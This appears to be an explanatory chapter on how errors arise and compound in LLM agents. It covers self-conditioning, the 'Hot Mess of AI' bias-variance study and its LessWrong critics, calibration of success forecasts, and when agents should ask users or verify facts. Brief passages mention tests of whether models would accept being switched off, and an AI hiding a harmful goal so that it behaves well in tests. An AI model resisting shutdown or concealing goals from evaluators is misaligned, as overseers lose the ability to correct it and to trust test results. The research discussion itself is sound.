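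Self-conditioning acts only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why a run starts to go wrong. Under the (1 − ε)^T argument, the task has already failed by then. The effect matters for tasks in which some mistakes can be tolerated or repaired, because it makes further mistakes more likely just when the agent needs to recover. Suppose the error rate is 1% plus 0.9 times the share of earlier turns that went wrong. In the long run this share, f, satisfies f = 0.01 + 0.9f, so it approaches 10%, ten times the error rate with a clean record. A constant steering error grew tenfold in the same way when feedback left nine tenths of the robot's offset at each step.

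The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had been trained with rewards for correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns helped models without such training, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

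Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured the largest number of additions that a model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. Models that had to answer without reasoning first failed beyond about six additions. All of these models date from 2025, and the researchers note that the results describe particular models, not a permanent limit of the technology.

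### Failures that vary from run to run

An agent that fails a task may fail it in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which pattern is more common. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into

error = bias² + variance

As before, bias is the gap between the average result and the correct one, but the variance here is between runs of one fixed model, not between models retrained on new records. Their main measure, which they call error incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

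incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake in every run. The researchers connect this to the familiar worry that a capable AI system will consistently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. High values mean that the model behaves like a "hot mess", with mistakes that vary from run to run.

One of the tests was SWE-Bench, in which agents fix faults in real software and unit tests check the result. If there are two unit tests, an agent that always passes the first and always fails the second has an error of 0.5, all of it bias. An agent that passes each test in a random half of its runs has the same error, but half of it is variance. For a test that an agent passes with probability q, the squared bias is (1 − q)², the variance is q(1 − q) and the error is 1 − q. The incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, therefore equals the pass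 rate q. A value close to 1 means that the agent rarely fails the test and does not indicate wild behaviour.

A model's answers varied between runs because language models pick each token at random, weighted by probability, and, in some tests, because the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt. This variance most resembles the randomness of the robot's own policy in the corridor, and it doesn't fit neatly into either kind of uncertainty. The correct answers were fixed, and a designer could remove much of the variance by always choosing the most probable token, so it isn't noise in the task. It also isn't a measure of ignorance, although ignorance can contribute to it. A model with no basis for choosing between two answers may give each half the time, but a model may also vary between several good ways of doing a task it does well.

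The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Besides SWE-Bench, they used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as whether it would accept being switched off. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared error with log loss, which splits in a similar way.

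Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. This comparison removes differences between questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

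Deliberately allowing more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each contribute half of the error, averaging ten answers lowers the incoherence from 50% to about 9%. An agent can't average over several attempts in this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

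The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, both bias and variance fell as the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters. On easy questions variance fell faster than bias, so incoherence decreased. On the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias and incoherence increased, though this trend was noisy. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

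The last experiment is a form of behaviour cloning. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a program that walks downhill to the minimum of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the location of the minimum and A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Each transformer learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. It then had to walk by itself, starting each step from where its own last step had ended. Incoherence rose along the walk. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but the bias shrank much faster, so a larger share of their remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to walk there reliably.

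They take this as evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and think research on that problem becomes relatively more important.

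### Criticism of the Hot Mess study

Critics on LessWrong argued that the study overstated its results. One pointed out that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, but the abstract emphasised the cases where it rose. One of the study's authors replied that incoherence rose in two of the three settings that compared it with intelligence, and that the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust. But those two settings were the survey, which measures opinions, and the small transformers. For language models on ordinary questions, the evidence is mixed on whether incoherence rises or falls with size.

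The critic also objected to measuring incoherence as a ratio. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its variance was tiny but its bias was even smaller. The ratio would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. The author accepted the second point. He thought a high ratio would still be good news in the first case, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary from run to run.

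Another reader called the result on task length trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes, so mistakes must account for more of the error. This does not follow for unit tests. If an agent's pass rate fell from 60% to 40% on every test, its incoherence would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.4. The comparison of long and short runs on the same question also counts against the objection, because their accuracy hardly differed.

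Another objection to the measure is that an AI hiding a harmful goal would behave well in tests, so its few errors there could be inconsistent even if it later pursued the goal steadily. The author replied that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. This is true of its behaviour as a whole but doesn't help a researcher who sees only the tests. Randomness can also be useful. In many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random with the right probabilities, and a reader who used language models for creative writing wanted their output to vary.

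Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post in response. The author who had replied to the critic admitted that they had written it too hastily. The revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and makes clear that the measure does not show how often a model fails. A second author wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that they had measured only how consistent errors are across runs, not whether the errors within a single run are related.

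High incoherence across an agent's runs doesn't imply that its errors average out over a long task. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two wrong readings of its instructions and follows that reading for a hundred steps. Its errors vary from run to run, so much of the total error counts as variance. But the errors within a run all come from the same misreading, so they accumulate instead of cancelling.

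A separate LessWrong post argued that the ratio combines three distinct failures. In the first, an agent reads an important instruction early in a long task but later loses track of it. In the second, it never obtains information that a single question or search would have provided. In the third, it has all the information and considers it but still chooses badly, because its training left a gap or gave it conflicting principles.

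To tell them apart, the post proposes repeating the failed runs with the important instruction restated just before the decision. Runs that now succeed would belong to the first type. Researchers would then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. This should correct the second type, and any remaining failures would belong to the third. The author expects the first type to be the most common on long tasks but did not run the test. If that is right, agents could become more incoherent on longer tasks without any change in their goals, and reminders would help more than retraining.

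### Forecasts of success during a task

An agent could avoid some failures by stopping or asking for help when its chance of success is low, but it needs a reliable estimate of that chance while it is still working. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on such estimates and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, the method, and the stage of the agent's work. They add three sources of uncertainty to the usual two, aleatoric and epistemic.

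| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The user's request has several reasonable meanings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model lacks a fact or its knowledge is out of date | Look it up, or pass the task on |
| Tools and environment | Two search results conflict | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated | The agent misread a file early on and built on the mistake | Make a new plan or undo steps |
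| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share a mistake | Weigh their claims, keep dissenting views |

The survey acknowledges that the categories overlap. A single call to an unreliable tool is noisy, but the agent can often reduce the noise by calling the tool again. The standard formulas are also hard to apply because they measure disagreement among several plausible models, and a company usually deploys only one. With one model there is no disagreement, so the formulas count all of its uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the uncertainty comes from a missing fact.

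A simpler approach is to ask the agent for the probability that it will succeed. Such forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs with a forecast of 70% succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a measure of calibration, TC-ECE. They collect forecasts at many points in many runs, group similar forecasts, and average the gaps between each group's average forecast and its success rate. They also recommend reporting the gaps separately for early and late steps.

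The test used 300 HotpotQA questions, which require an agent to combine facts from several articles within six steps, and the household tasks in ALFWorld. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
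| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Late in a run, the forecasts were much too high for all four combinations, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. A likely reason is that runs still going near the step limit have usually gone wrong, and the agents' forecasts did not account for this enough. In the first test, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit did.

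An overall average can hide errors that change during a run. For Qwen2.5-32B, the TC-ECE was 0.125 because forecasts that were too low early on partly cancelled those that were too high later. A standard correction, fitted to all the forecasts together, reduced the figure to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. A forecast based only on the step number scored 0.046, much better than the agent's uncorrected forecasts, but it was hardly better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones. The agent's forecasts were only slightly better at this.

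Multiplying the agent's confidence in its separate steps also worked badly. When Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. The multiplication compounded the agent's overconfidence. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, this overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the result as the correlation did.

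Whether to interrupt an agent's run depends on how much the interruption would improve the result, so even an accurate forecast of errors is not enough to decide. An agent may be equally likely to open the wrong file and to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. Researchers do not yet have a standard way to estimate how much an interruption would help.

### Asking the user or checking the world

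If an agent does stop, it must decide where to look for the missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system that asks the user when the user's goal is unclear and runs a search or check when the facts are uncertain. They tested it on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The missing information in these tasks concerned the world in 89% of cases and the user's wishes in 11%.

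The system first generates several possible interpretations of what the customer wants, five in the experiments. For each interpretation g it estimates the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions a. It then splits the entropy of the next action in the same way as for the coins:

H(a) = I(a; g) + E[H(a | g)]

The first term is high if different interpretations call for different actions, and the second is high if the right action is unclear even when the interpretation is fixed.

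For example, suppose a customer asks for "a later flight". If this could equally mean later the same day or the next day, and each meaning clearly calls for a different booking, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the agent should ask the customer. If the meaning is clear but the agent thinks the ticket is equally likely to allow or forbid changes, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, so it should look up the ticket. When both terms are high, the system asks first, because the answer may determine which facts it needs to check.

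Li and colleagues call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. This differs from the coins, where the mutual information was the epistemic part. Under the working definition from structural engineering, both terms are epistemic, because the agent can reduce one by asking a question and the other by searching. Knowing who has the answer is more useful to the agent than these labels.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B as the agent, with success rates averaged over the two domains.

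| Method | Success rate (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Only checks | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Only questions | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Model chooses between them without the formula | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| Full system | 28.2 | 21.3 |

Checking alone worked well on the airline tasks, with a success rate of 30%, but on the shop tasks it did slightly worse than the agent without help. Using both sources was better on average. The evidence for the entropy formula itself is weaker, because the full system was only 2.4 points ahead of the version in which a model chose without the formula, and the test had only 165 tasks.

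How the agent phrased its questions also affected the success rate. A small model writes the questions, and Li and colleagues trained it with a reward for answers that made the customer's goal or the correct next action easier to identify. Without this training, the success rate was 22.5%. The trained model also helped stronger agents, raising the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%, although a larger, untrained question writer reached 46.9%.
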